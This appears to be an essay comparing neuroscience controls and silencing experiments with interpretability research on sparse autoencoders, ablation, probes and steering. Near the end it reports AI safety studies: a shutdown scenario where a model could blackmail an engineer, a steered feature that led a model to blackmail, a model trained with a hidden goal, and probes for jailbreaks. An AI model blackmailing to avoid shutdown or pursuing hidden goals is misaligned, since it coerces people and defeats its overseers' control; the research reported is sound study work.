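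Reconstruction error can't determine how large the dictionary should be either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active feature at a time, by giving every possible pattern of activity its own entry, which would be perfectly sparse but explain nothing. At ordinary sizes, larger dictionaries split broad features into narrower ones, and the limit on size is often practical. chanind-goodfire notes in the Goodfire post *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* that GPU memory limits the number of features, and shows how lower-precision arithmetic can fit about a million on a single GPU. Good reconstruction scores are also weak support for any particular dictionary, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that dictionaries whose directions had barely moved from random ones could match fully trained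 SAEs.

These choices are less dangerous than choosing a variable in advance, because none of them determines what a feature should mean. They are also easy to vary. An AI researcher can train several SAEs on the same activity and keep the findings that hold across them, whereas Georgopoulos and colleagues could not have recorded the same reaches again with a different theory of movement built into the experiment. Olshausen and Field ran a small test of this kind when they tried three penalties.

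Researchers still rely on their own judgement to label learned features, much as they did when they chose the features themselves. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responded at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every use of "stop" scored highly on an automated test, because the test mostly checked whether the description covered the cases where the feature was active. It gave too little weight to cases where the description applied but the feature was inactive. Checking those cases takes a lot of resources, and Gao and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific. Learning the features has given researchers more units to label and made the labels harder to check.

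## Striatal value neurons and random networks: selectivity reported without a control

One way to test a method for finding selective units is to run it on data that should contain none. Neuroscientists who searched for neurons that track the value of an action mostly skipped this test. When two researchers ran it in 2018, the method classified neurons from unrelated experiments as value neurons about as often as it had classified neurons in the published studies.

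### Action values in the striatum

The striatum lies deep in the brain and helps animals learn from reward. In a typical experiment, an animal chooses again and again between two actions, each of which pays off with some probability. A popular theory holds that the animal keeps a running estimate of the reward it can expect from each action, called the action value. After each trial, a standard model updates the value of the chosen action i:

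$$Q_i(t+1) = Q_i(t) + \alpha\,[R(t) - Q_i(t)]$$

R is 1 if the animal got a reward and 0 if it did not, and α is the learning rate. If a value is 0.5 and α is 0.1, a reward raises it to 0.55. The other action's value does not change. The larger the difference Q₁ − Q₂, the more likely the animal is to choose action 1.

Researchers can't observe these values, so they find the settings that best fit the animal's choices and use them to calculate Q₁ and Q₂ for every trial. They then regress each neuron's spike count on both values. A coefficient counts as significant if its t-value, the coefficient divided by its standard error, is above 2 or below −2. A neuron counts as an action-value neuron if exactly one of its two coefficients is significant. Several prominent studies using methods like this reported that 10 to 40% of striatal neurons represent action values.

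In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated an animal learning such a task in sessions of about 174 trials, and compared its action values with the activity of several kinds of neurons. Some simulated neurons had firing rates that followed one of the values, while others had rates that followed a random walk, changing by a small random step on each trial. They also used real recordings from other laboratories, which could have no connection with the simulated animal's values. About 9.5% of unrelated neurons should pass the test for action-value selectivity by chance.

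| Neurons | Follow an action value? | Passed as action-value neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated value neurons | Yes | 42% |
| Simulated random walks | No | 42% |
| Monkey motor cortex (89 neurons) | No | 36% |
| Anaesthetised rat auditory cortex (39 neurons) | No | 23% |
| Rat basal ganglia, paired with simulated values | No | 43% |

The test therefore picked out neurons that drifted at random just as often as neurons built to follow an action value.

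### Two independent random walks

The error comes from treating trials as independent evidence. Suppose two people each toss their own coin 160 times, moving a counter up for heads and down for tails. One counter stands for an action value and the other for a firing rate. Real action values depend on rewards rather than coin tosses, but they also change slowly.

1. Each counter starts a trial where the last one left it, so its positions on neighbouring trials are nearly the same. It tends to spend long stretches above its own average and long stretches below it.
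2. Some of these stretches overlap by accident. If both counters happen to be high early and low later, their positions correlate positively, and if one rises while the other falls, they correlate negatively. Correlations of about 0.5 in either direction are typical.
3. The usual test converts a correlation r over n trials into a t-value on the assumption that the trials are independent:

$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

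4. With r = 0.5 and n = 160, t is about 7.3, far above the threshold of 2. If the trials really were independent, a typical r would be only about 0.08 and t would be about 1.

The 160 trials contain only a few independent coincidences, each counted many times. Running the experiment for longer doesn't help, because the typical correlation between two random walks stays near 0.5 however long they are, and at 640 trials it gives a t of 14.6. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks in their simulated sessions and got no fewer false positives. (Their rate was 42% and not much higher partly because random variation in spiking weakens the correlations, and partly because some neurons correlated with both values.)

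They addressed this with a permutation test. A neuron that tracks value should correlate better with the values from its own session than with values from other days, which drift in the same way but cannot have influenced it. They applied the test to another group's recordings of 214 neurons in the rat basal ganglia. An ordinary regression on the animals' own action values had classified 32% of these as action-value neurons. The permutation test classified 3.6%, when chance alone would give about 2% at the threshold they used.

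The striatum may still represent action values. The permutation test is less sensitive and found only 29% of the simulated value neurons. The rat recordings came from the ventral striatum and a neighbouring region, where the original study had reported relatively few value neurons. Raw data from the best-known recordings in the dorsal striatum were not public. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein concluded only that the claim still needed a proper test.

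They also found a second problem, unrelated to drift. They simulated an animal that learned directly which action to prefer and never computed the value of either. Of the neurons that tracked its probability of choosing action 1, 38% were misclassified as action-value neurons. That probability depends on the difference between the two fitted values, so these neurons correlate with both values, in opposite directions. Because of noise, often only one correlation reaches significance, and researchers then treat the other as absent.

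This is the motor cortex problem again, with variables that change together. The solution is also similar, since it relies on a variable for which the two accounts predict different results:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Q_1+Q_2,\;Q_1-Q_2) = \mathrm{Var}(Q_1) - \mathrm{Var}(Q_2)$$

If the two values vary equally, their sum and difference are uncorrelated. A neuron that follows the animal's preference should then correlate only with the difference, while a neuron that follows one value should correlate with both the sum and the difference. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an experiment that mixed the reward probabilities at random from trial to trial, and counted a neuron as representing a value only if it correlated with both. Only 0.2% of random walks and 5% of preference neurons met this criterion, compared with 32% of value neurons.

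### Value coding under stricter tests

In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) applied four stricter tests to their own earlier recordings from eight brain areas in 27 rats. Two tests kept the neuron's activity but replaced the behaviour, either with behaviour from other sessions or with sessions simulated by a model fitted to the same animal. The other two kept the behaviour but replaced the neuron's activity with artificial activity that drifted just as slowly but at different times. On simulated neurons with no relation to value, all four tests gave about the expected 5% false positives.

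In the real recordings, three of the tests found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. The session permutation test found fewer, but still more than chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum. Shin and colleagues argue that this test may be too strict for their data. The rats' sessions had similar block lengths, and the better side always switched at the start of a block, so values in different sessions often rose and fell together. A neuron that tracks value will then also correlate with values from other sessions, so its correlation with its own session must be stronger to count as significant.

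Their argument is reasonable, and it shows that a control can fail by being too similar to the real thing. Their own simulation may be too lenient, though. To check for false positives, they generated firing rates by the rule

$$x(t) = 0.8\,x(t-1) + \epsilon,$$

where ε is fresh noise. Under this rule, only about a tenth of any disturbance is left after ten trials (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), whereas a random walk never loses any of it. They chose 0.8 to match how similar their neurons' firing was from one trial to the next, but Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had warned that the drift that matters takes tens of trials. This may be why the two groups disagree about one older method, which adds the spike counts of recent trials to the regression. Shin and colleagues found that it brought false positives down to chance, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that it did not. The tests with artificial neural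 activity are more convincing on this point, because they preserve the recorded neuron's own drift at slow and fast timescales alike.

On the second problem, Shin and colleagues found that many neurons carried mixtures of action value, the sum of the two values, and their difference. They suggest that these neurons may show random mixed selectivity, with the weight of each signal varying continuously across neurons. Stricter tests therefore still find some signal related to value, but the evidence for a distinct category of action-value neurons is weaker.

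*VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) describes a causal experiment, which goes beyond finding a correlation in an ordinary learning task. Researchers stimulated dopamine neurons in mice while recording 5,109 striatal units, and report that the stimulation was enough to create action-value responses in some of them. But they still estimated the values from choices with the same kind of learning model, so stimulation alone does not remove the need to control for drift.

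### Smooth data and population methods

Analyzing whole populations of neurons does not remove the problem, because smooth activity produces misleading patterns there too. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a demonstration by Maxwell Shinn from the same year. Shinn applied principal component analysis (PCA) to signals that were smooth in time or space, or were shifted copies of each other. The resulting components looked like oscillations, even though the data contained none.

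Random walks show how this happens. Take a large number of neurons whose rates are independent random walks over a period T, and subtract each neuron's average. The time course of the k-th component then approaches

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{k\pi t}{T}\right), \quad\text{with a share } \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2} \text{ of the variance.}$$

The first component accounts for about 61% of the variance and the second for about 15%. Plotting the second against the first gives a smooth U-shaped curve. The population appears to follow a simple path in two dimensions, even though the neurons are unrelated to each other. PCA has correctly found the directions of greatest variance, but it would be a mistake to give those directions a biological meaning.

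Shuffling the data is the obvious control, but it can destroy too much structure. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (2020) examines whether a population's code stays stable over time. A code can look stable simply because the population's activity has few dimensions, which leaves it little room to change, or because each neuron's activity changes smoothly and slowly. Shuffling across time points destroys the smoothness, and shuffling across task conditions destroys the dimensionality. If the real data then look more stable than the shuffled data, the loss of that property alone may explain the difference.

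In 2017 Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham proposed a more careful control. It generates artificial data sets with the same averages as the recordings and the same correlations across time, neurons and conditions, but no further coordination. Researchers run their analysis on many such data sets and compare the results with those from the real recordings. A rotation that appears just as strongly in the artificial data is a by-product of those simpler properties.

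Other groups have since used this control. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* (2019) used it to test for rotations in people with paralysis, and *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* used it with 1,000 artificial data sets. In the second study, the rotations in the monkeys' neurons were significant, but not when the researchers cut the number of neurons to match the much smaller number of muscle signals. A failure to beat the control can therefore result from having too few signals, so the researchers compared the muscles with equally small samples of neurons.

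Transformers produce a similar illusion. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so a token's activity can drift like a random walk from layer to layer. *The purposeful drunkard*, a forum post, points out that seeing a random walk there does not amount to finding a pattern in how the layers process the data. A smooth curve in the first two principal components would not be evidence of one either.

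### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A strong control for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model. A model's embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens when text first enters it.

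| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | Random, from before training | Random, from before training |
| Randomised with embeddings | Random, same mean and variance as the trained ones | Random, same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Randomised without embeddings | Learned | Random, same mean and variance as the trained ones |
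| Control | New noise each time a token appears | Learned |

The dictionaries had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active at once. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model read the top passages and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones on which the feature was active. The score is the probability that the language model rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

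In the largest model, the trained version's scores overlapped with those of the three random ones, while the control stayed near 0.5. Reconstruction scores for the random versions were also mostly closer to the trained model's than to the control's. Heap and colleagues trained the SAEs for two of the models on ten times as much data, and the pattern did not change. In one model they also trained SAEs with only twice as many features as dimensions and four features active at once. These reconstructed the activity much worse, but their explanations scored about as well.

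Random models scored relatively badly at the smallest size. This fits the founding study by Bricken and colleagues, which found that the scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the scores on large models. But Pythia's largest version is still small by current standards, and the trend may not continue.

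Loss recovered cannot be compared at all, because a random model predicts text terribly with or without the SAE.

The measure that did separate the models was how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. Let pᵢ be the share of a feature's total activity, in its top passages, that falls on token i. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i ,$$

which is zero if the feature is active on a single token and rises as more tokens share the activity. In the trained models it increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers respond to more abstract properties. In the random models it stayed low. Some features in the trained model were active on many different tokens and still had explanations that fitted. In the random models, features that covered more tokens generally had worse explanations.

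A feature from layer 20 of one random model shows what kind of feature can score well. It is active on the token "Stark", regardless of the word's meaning. Its top passages mention the Starkville symphony orchestra, a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions and the superhero Tony Stark. The explanation described the feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, so even a very simple feature could get a poor label.

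This feature really does respond to "Stark", unlike in the striatal case, where the random-walk neurons had no relation to the values they seemed to follow. The unsupported step here would be to treat a high average score as evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned. Entropy is only a rough guide to whether it has. A feature that counts the words in a sentence would have high entropy without being abstract in any interesting sense, and tracking a single token may be useful to a trained model.

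Drift has a closer counterpart in text, because tokens from the same document are not independent. If a feature stays active throughout legal documents, then 10,000 tokens from 20 documents provide about 20 pieces of evidence on whether it follows legal language. A test that treats all 10,000 as independent will find significant correlations with almost anything that varies from document to document, such as formality or the date of writing. The permutation test for the striatum would work here too if researchers swapped labels between whole documents and left the tokens in order.

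### How a random network keeps the structure of text

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the high scores, and toy experiments gave some support to both. The first is that the structure is already in the text. Any given word is rare, so a list z of which words or topics are present is mostly zeros. Suppose the model's input is x = Dz + ε, where each column of D is the direction for one item and ε is a little noise. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

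$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon .$$

The random layer changes the directions but leaves the sparse list z unchanged, so an SAE may be able to recover z after the layer as well as before it.

The second explanation is that random layers make activity sparser. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small untrained network with a ReLU. SAEs could describe its outputs almost as sparsely when the input was Gaussian noise as when it had sparse features built in. GloVe word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through such a network.

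They leave open which explanation matters more for transformers. Their control suggests that the text plays a large role. It kept all the trained weights and only stopped each token from having a consistent embedding, yet the explanation scores fell almost to chance.

One defence of SAEs is that they described the random models accurately, since a random transformer does carry token identity from layer to layer. Heap and colleagues accept this, and say that SAEs may capture much more in trained models. In chess, Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that useful chess concepts need not be rare in the way words are, so a random chess model has less sparse structure in its input to pass on. Together, these results count against the average explanation score more than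 against the SAE.

### Random models and random dictionaries

A random model shows how high the scores go when the model has learned nothing. Testing whether the SAE has learned anything about a trained model requires a different control, which keeps the trained model and makes the dictionary random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used this control in 2026 and found that nearly random directions could match fully trained ones.

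Luck is unlikely to explain that result. Among 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the one closest to any particular feature has a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with it (1 would be a perfect match). A likelier reason, at least for the explanation scores, is that they depend on when a feature is active and not on its direction in the dictionary. Steering the model or removing a feature's contribution does use that direction, so a random dictionary is an especially useful control for those experiments.

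Null models do not yet seem to be routine in feature research. Bricken and colleagues used a random transformer early on, in 2023, but two years later Heap and colleagues were still recommending that others adopt it as standard practice. Some of the 2026 work on single neurons includes random directions as a baseline. Neuroscientists, by contrast, were routinely using Elsayed and Cunningham's control within a few years of its publication.

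Researchers who report only an average explanation score for a trained model are repeating the mistake made with striatal value neurons, which was to report selectivity without a control. They can get a control more easily than neuroscientists could, because they can randomise a model's weights and train a second SAE on it, whereas nobody can record from an otherwise identical brain that has learned nothing.

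## Parietal decision neurons and model steering: selective units that behaviour may not need

The controls in the striatal studies tested whether the neurons' selectivity was real, but a neuron can track a variable closely and still contribute little to behaviour. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of a monkey's parietal cortex, neurons track a decision so closely as it forms that a leading theory held that they add up the evidence for it. In 2016, researchers silenced LIP, and their monkeys made decisions about as well as before.

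### Silencing two areas in the same task

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) trained macaques to judge which way a pattern was moving. Each monkey kept its eyes still while it watched about a second of motion, then looked at one of two targets to report the direction. The researchers recorded from LIP and the middle temporal area (MT). MT neurons fired according to the strength and direction of the motion. LIP neurons behaved more like a running total, with firing rates that climbed or fell steadily, and faster when the motion was stronger.

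To measure how closely a neuron followed the choice itself, they compared trials with the same motion but different choices. Choice probability is the chance that the neuron fires more on a random trial that ended in one choice than on a random trial that ended in the other, so 0.5 means no relation. They then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, and confirmed with electrodes a millimetre away that the cells had stopped firing.

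| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Silencing sessions | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

Silencing LIP did not bias the monkeys towards either target in the motion task. In a control task, where they were free to look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the side opposite the silenced area 8.88% less often, and their eye movements landed less accurately. So the drug had worked and LIP contributed to the control task, but the monkeys hardly seemed to need it for the motion task.

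The pattern looks paradoxical, but a simple model produces it. Let ρ be the correlation, over trials with the same motion, between a neuron's firing and the quantity that settles the choice. If both vary in a bell-shaped way, then

$$\text{choice probability} = \frac12 + \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{2-\rho^2}}\right).$$

Suppose the choice depends on the sum of 100 neurons with independent noise. Each neuron's correlation with the sum is 1/√100, or 0.1, which gives a choice probability of about 0.545, yet without these neurons the monkey could only guess. Now suppose a bystander neuron receives a copy of the sum plus independent noise with twice the sum's standard deviation. Its correlation with the sum is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and its choice probability is about 0.70, although the choice doesn't depend on it. Real neurons share some of their noise, so this example can't be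 used to estimate how many MT neurons a monkey uses, but it shows why neurons nearest the outcome can correlate with it more strongly than the neurons that determine it.

Katz and colleagues suggested that LIP's signals might be feedback from wherever the decision is made, or a by-product of long training. They also left open the possibility that LIP contributes to decisions alongside other areas that can make them without it.

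### What silencing can miss, and what it can exaggerate

The researchers had put one of the two targets in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons covered, and they pointed out that nobody had yet tried putting the motion there. Yang Zhou and David Freedman later reported in *Science* that the posterior parietal cortex, which includes LIP, does play a causal role in perceptual decisions, according to Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions*. *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making* summarises the finding as a larger role in evaluating what the monkey sees than in selecting the action. According to *Anatomical circuits for flexible spatial mapping by single neurons*, some LIP neurons respond to a stimulus in one place and to an eye movement towards another. The effect of silencing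 them would then depend on where the experimenter put the stimulus and targets, which could reconcile some of the conflicting results.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) replied more directly in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They first mapped how far the relevant LIP neurons extended, then silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as the earlier studies had. Two monkeys judged motion, and two judged which of two flashes came first. In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced tissue less often. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right about 60% of the time when that target was correct, and 80 to 100% of the time when the other one was.

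The bias then faded and was nearly gone after 500 trials. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next. The neurons stayed silent throughout, so other parts of the brain must have compensated. An experimenter who looked only at the average over a long session could miss the deficit.

Katz and colleagues had looked for compensation within and across sessions and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections silenced only some of the relevant neurons. They add that the motion in that experiment may have been so easy to see that the monkeys did not need to add up evidence over time. This is plausible, but it also narrows the original theory it defends, since LIP is then necessary only for some decisions and only for a while. The deficit was mostly a bias towards one side, and the effect on sensitivity varied between animals.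 Jeurissen and colleagues argue that a bias should be expected when the LIP in the other hemisphere still has the evidence for both sides.

*A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports a different deficit after researchers silenced the superior colliculus, a midbrain area involved in decisions and the control of eye movements. The monkeys took longer to decide, especially when the motion was weak, as if they needed more evidence before committing. We learn more about an area's role from details like this than from whether accuracy drops.

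A minimal example shows how a real contribution can escape a silencing experiment. Suppose two units both carry the decision variable, and the output is

$$y = \max(x_1, x_2).$$

If both units are at 5, silencing either one leaves y at 5, and silencing both reduces it to 0. Someone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Silencing can also make an area look more important than it is. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) deliberately chose areas that animals can do without. One was Nif, the zebra finch song region in Hu and colleagues' example. They silenced it with muscimol in five birds, which sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs were as variable and unstructured as a young bird's first attempts. They destroyed Nif in five other birds, which sang nearly normally when they resumed singing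 two days later.

Recordings from HVC, the area thought to generate the timing of the song, explained the difference. HVC activity collapsed when it lost its input from Nif, then returned to its old pattern over the next few days as the song recovered. Much of the recovery in timing happened overnight, when the birds were not practising. Rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, showed the same contrast. Silencing their motor cortex ruined the skill, but when the researchers later destroyed that cortex in one of the rats, it performed as well as ever ten days afterwards. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, they discovered the effect after an injection accidentally damaged one animal's motor cortex.

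Both errors can happen in an artificial network. Its weights stay fixed during a test, so it cannot learn to compensate over hundreds of trials, but later components may still make up for a missing one immediately. The network also cannot recover from a shock, so if zeroing a unit pushes later layers into a state they never reach in ordinary use, the disruption is as strong on the thousandth input as on the first. AI researchers reduce this problem by replacing the unit's activity with its value on another ordinary input instead of with zero.

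### Ablating selective units in image networks

AI researchers ran their own version of the LIP experiment in 2018, before SAEs became popular. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed a selectivity index from neuroscience. For each unit in an image classifier, they compared its average activity for its favourite class of image, μ_max, with its average for all other classes, μ_rest:

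$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. Each unit was then held at zero to measure how much worse the network did. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. An explanation of these networks based on their most selective units would therefore have relied on some of the least important ones.

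Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that Morcos and colleagues had missed the damage by measuring overall accuracy. Zhou's group ablated units in a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Overall accuracy is an average over all 365 classes, so a loss of 23 points in one class changes it by 0.06 points.

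For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over ten points. The largest loss was 50 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes inflates these figures a little, because each class had only 200 test images and some would do badly by chance. But chance cannot explain why the damaged classes were related to what the removed unit responded to. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls, for example, hurt the recognition of waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Removing the five units that mattered most for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, while removing random units had almost no effect. Selectivity predicted damage to individual classes well, even though it predicted overall damage as poorly as Morcos and colleagues had said.

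Leavitt and Morcos then asked whether networks need selective units at all. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), they argued that ablation can only show what an already trained network relies on, so they penalised class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need class selectivity, that it sometimes made them worse, and that reducing it made them more robust to naturally corrupted images. Penalising selectivity during training is closer to studying a bird that has recovered from losing Nif than to silencing Nif for an hour. The findings do not contradict the result about beds, because a network may depend on the selective units it happened to learn even if it could have learned to do without them.

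### Features against probes and prompts

It is easy to confuse whether a model uses an SAE feature with whether the feature is a good tool for researchers. If removing the feature doesn't change what the model does, the model doesn't use it. A feature the model does use may still not be the best tool, because another method may detect or control the behaviour better. Most of the disappointing results for SAEs since 2025 concern their value as tools.

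A simple case shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the model's output is a weighted sum of its activity, y = w · x, and a feature has direction d and strength f. Removing the feature changes the output by

$$\Delta y = -f\,(w\cdot d).$$

How well the feature detects a concept depends on how much f differs between texts with and without the concept. If the model spreads a concept over 20 features, it may use all of them even though each one alone is a poor detector. A direction can also be an excellent detector even when w · d = 0, like the bystander in the model of LIP.

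Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested features as detectors of harmful intent in users' prompts, and reported the results in a March 2025 post, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. Some of the prompts contained new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The researchers expected a probe that used only a few readable features to rely less on accidental correlations in the training data, and so to do better on jailbreaks it had never seen.

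An ordinary linear probe on the model's raw activity was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used one SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features fit them and did well on familiar kinds of prompt, but it was clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

The team also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity, which uses all the features at once. This probe also did worse on the new jailbreaks, so the SAE must have failed to capture some of the information about harmful intent. The dictionary itself was therefore at fault, not just the choice of features. None of these comparisons shows which information the model uses when it refuses a request.

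In a broader study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested probes in conditions where SAEs ought to have an advantage: little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and unfamiliar test data. SAE probes sometimes did better on a single data set, but adding them to a collection of standard methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers recalled that they were at first misled by promising results, which disappeared whenever they found a strong baseline. Baselines serve much the same purpose here as the unrelated recordings did in the striatal studies.

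*AxBench* (2025) tested control as well as detection, using Google's Gemma models. To steer with a feature, researchers add its direction to the model's activity while the model writes. A second language model then rates whether the answer contains the intended concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. Each rating goes from 0 to 2, and the score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

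An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. This penalises a common failure of steering, in which a stronger push brings in the concept but ruins the text. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89 on average, and SAE features scored about 0.17. In detection, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SAE features scored about 0.70. A much simpler method, which subtracts the average activity on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, scored about 0.94.

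These scores depend on the labels as well as the directions. AxBench used each feature to steer toward the concept in its automatic label, but as the motor cortex comparison suggested, a label drawn from a feature's top passages can be a poor guide to how the feature affects the output. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) selected and labelled features using examples marked by concept. Steering with these features performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of extra weights. Jørgensen and Hansen also found, contrary to an earlier study, that features did not have to be very sparse to steer well.

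So the dictionaries contained useful directions that the labels did not identify. But the rebuttal relies on marked examples, and people valued SAEs partly for finding concepts without them. Someone who has such examples can also train a probe or fine-tune the model directly. The comparison also covers only steering in a straight line along SAE features, and researchers have since steered models along curves and with single neurons.

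### Two features for "green"

In *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's interpretability team (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) investigated why features with similar labels can have different effects. They used features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reconstruct the outputs of MLP layers. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, they found two features that were active on the word "green". Both responded most strongly to passages about green in computer code, and both promoted tokens related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other made no difference.

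The two features differed in what they connected to. For every feature, the researchers ranked the later features it influenced, weighting each connection by how often the pair was active together. The feature that changed the answer led to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other led to features for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that web pages use for colours. So the researchers asked for the hex code of green and suppressed the second feature, and the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

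The second feature would have looked unused to anyone who asked only about grass. Similarly, the bed unit seemed to matter little until Zhou and colleagues looked at bedrooms, and LIP hardly mattered in Katz's motion task but affected free choices. "The model does not use this feature" is therefore a claim about every input on which the feature is active, so a single prompt can refute it but cannot establish it.

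To test the approach more widely, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing gives 0.5.

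| What the model saw about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Top passages | 0.457 |
| Top passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top passages and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Top passages alone were barely better than guessing. The downstream connections helped modestly. A score of 0.355 in a group of four means the right feature had an average rank of 2.1, compared with 2.5 by chance. Ten groups is a small sample, and the team had picked features that looked alike, so the usual labels presumably do better on features in general. But auditors often have to choose among similar features, because a search for a worrying concept can turn up several.

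One such search looked for features related to desperation. In a standard safety test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the test and refuses to take part. Several features looked relevant, but only one had connections that suggested acting out of desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that led the model to blackmail when used for steering.

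This is a striking success for the prediction, but it doesn't establish that the feature drives blackmail without steering. Strong steering may produce behaviour that the feature's ordinary activity never would. Katz and colleagues raised a similar problem with an earlier study in which stimulating LIP had changed monkeys' decisions, since stimulating a brain area can also activate the areas connected to it. A better test of the feature's ordinary role would be to find cases in which the model blackmails without steering, then remove the feature.

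Researchers who use feature labels to infer a unit's role from its selectivity repeat the central error neuroscientists made with LIP, but they can now test the inference more quickly. Katz's team needed months of training and 27 injections to compare two areas, while Goel and colleagues could suppress both "green" features, form a new hypothesis and check it with another prompt.

### Audits and the laboratories' change of course

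Features have also helped in audits, where researchers look for problems in a model without knowing exactly what they will find. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other researchers to discover it. According to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, which Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, SAEs helped to extract the goal. SAEs also revealed that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that they plan ahead. None of this required an SAE to beat a probe, since nobody can train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of. Ordinary semantic search of the training data was also a good way to find the hidden goal, which weakens that example as evidence for SAEs.

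In the same post, Nanda's team explained why they had turned away from SAEs. They had spent much of 2024 on them, largely trying to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, and now thought this had taught them little. Nobody could say how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The tests on harmful intent had been more informative because SAEs could fail them. The team concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody has specified in advance, but that someone who already knows what to study is better off building a data set for it. They gave SAE research a lower priority, and more generally replaced the aim of fully reverse-engineering networks with "proxy tasks", measurable stand-ins for problems that matter to safety.

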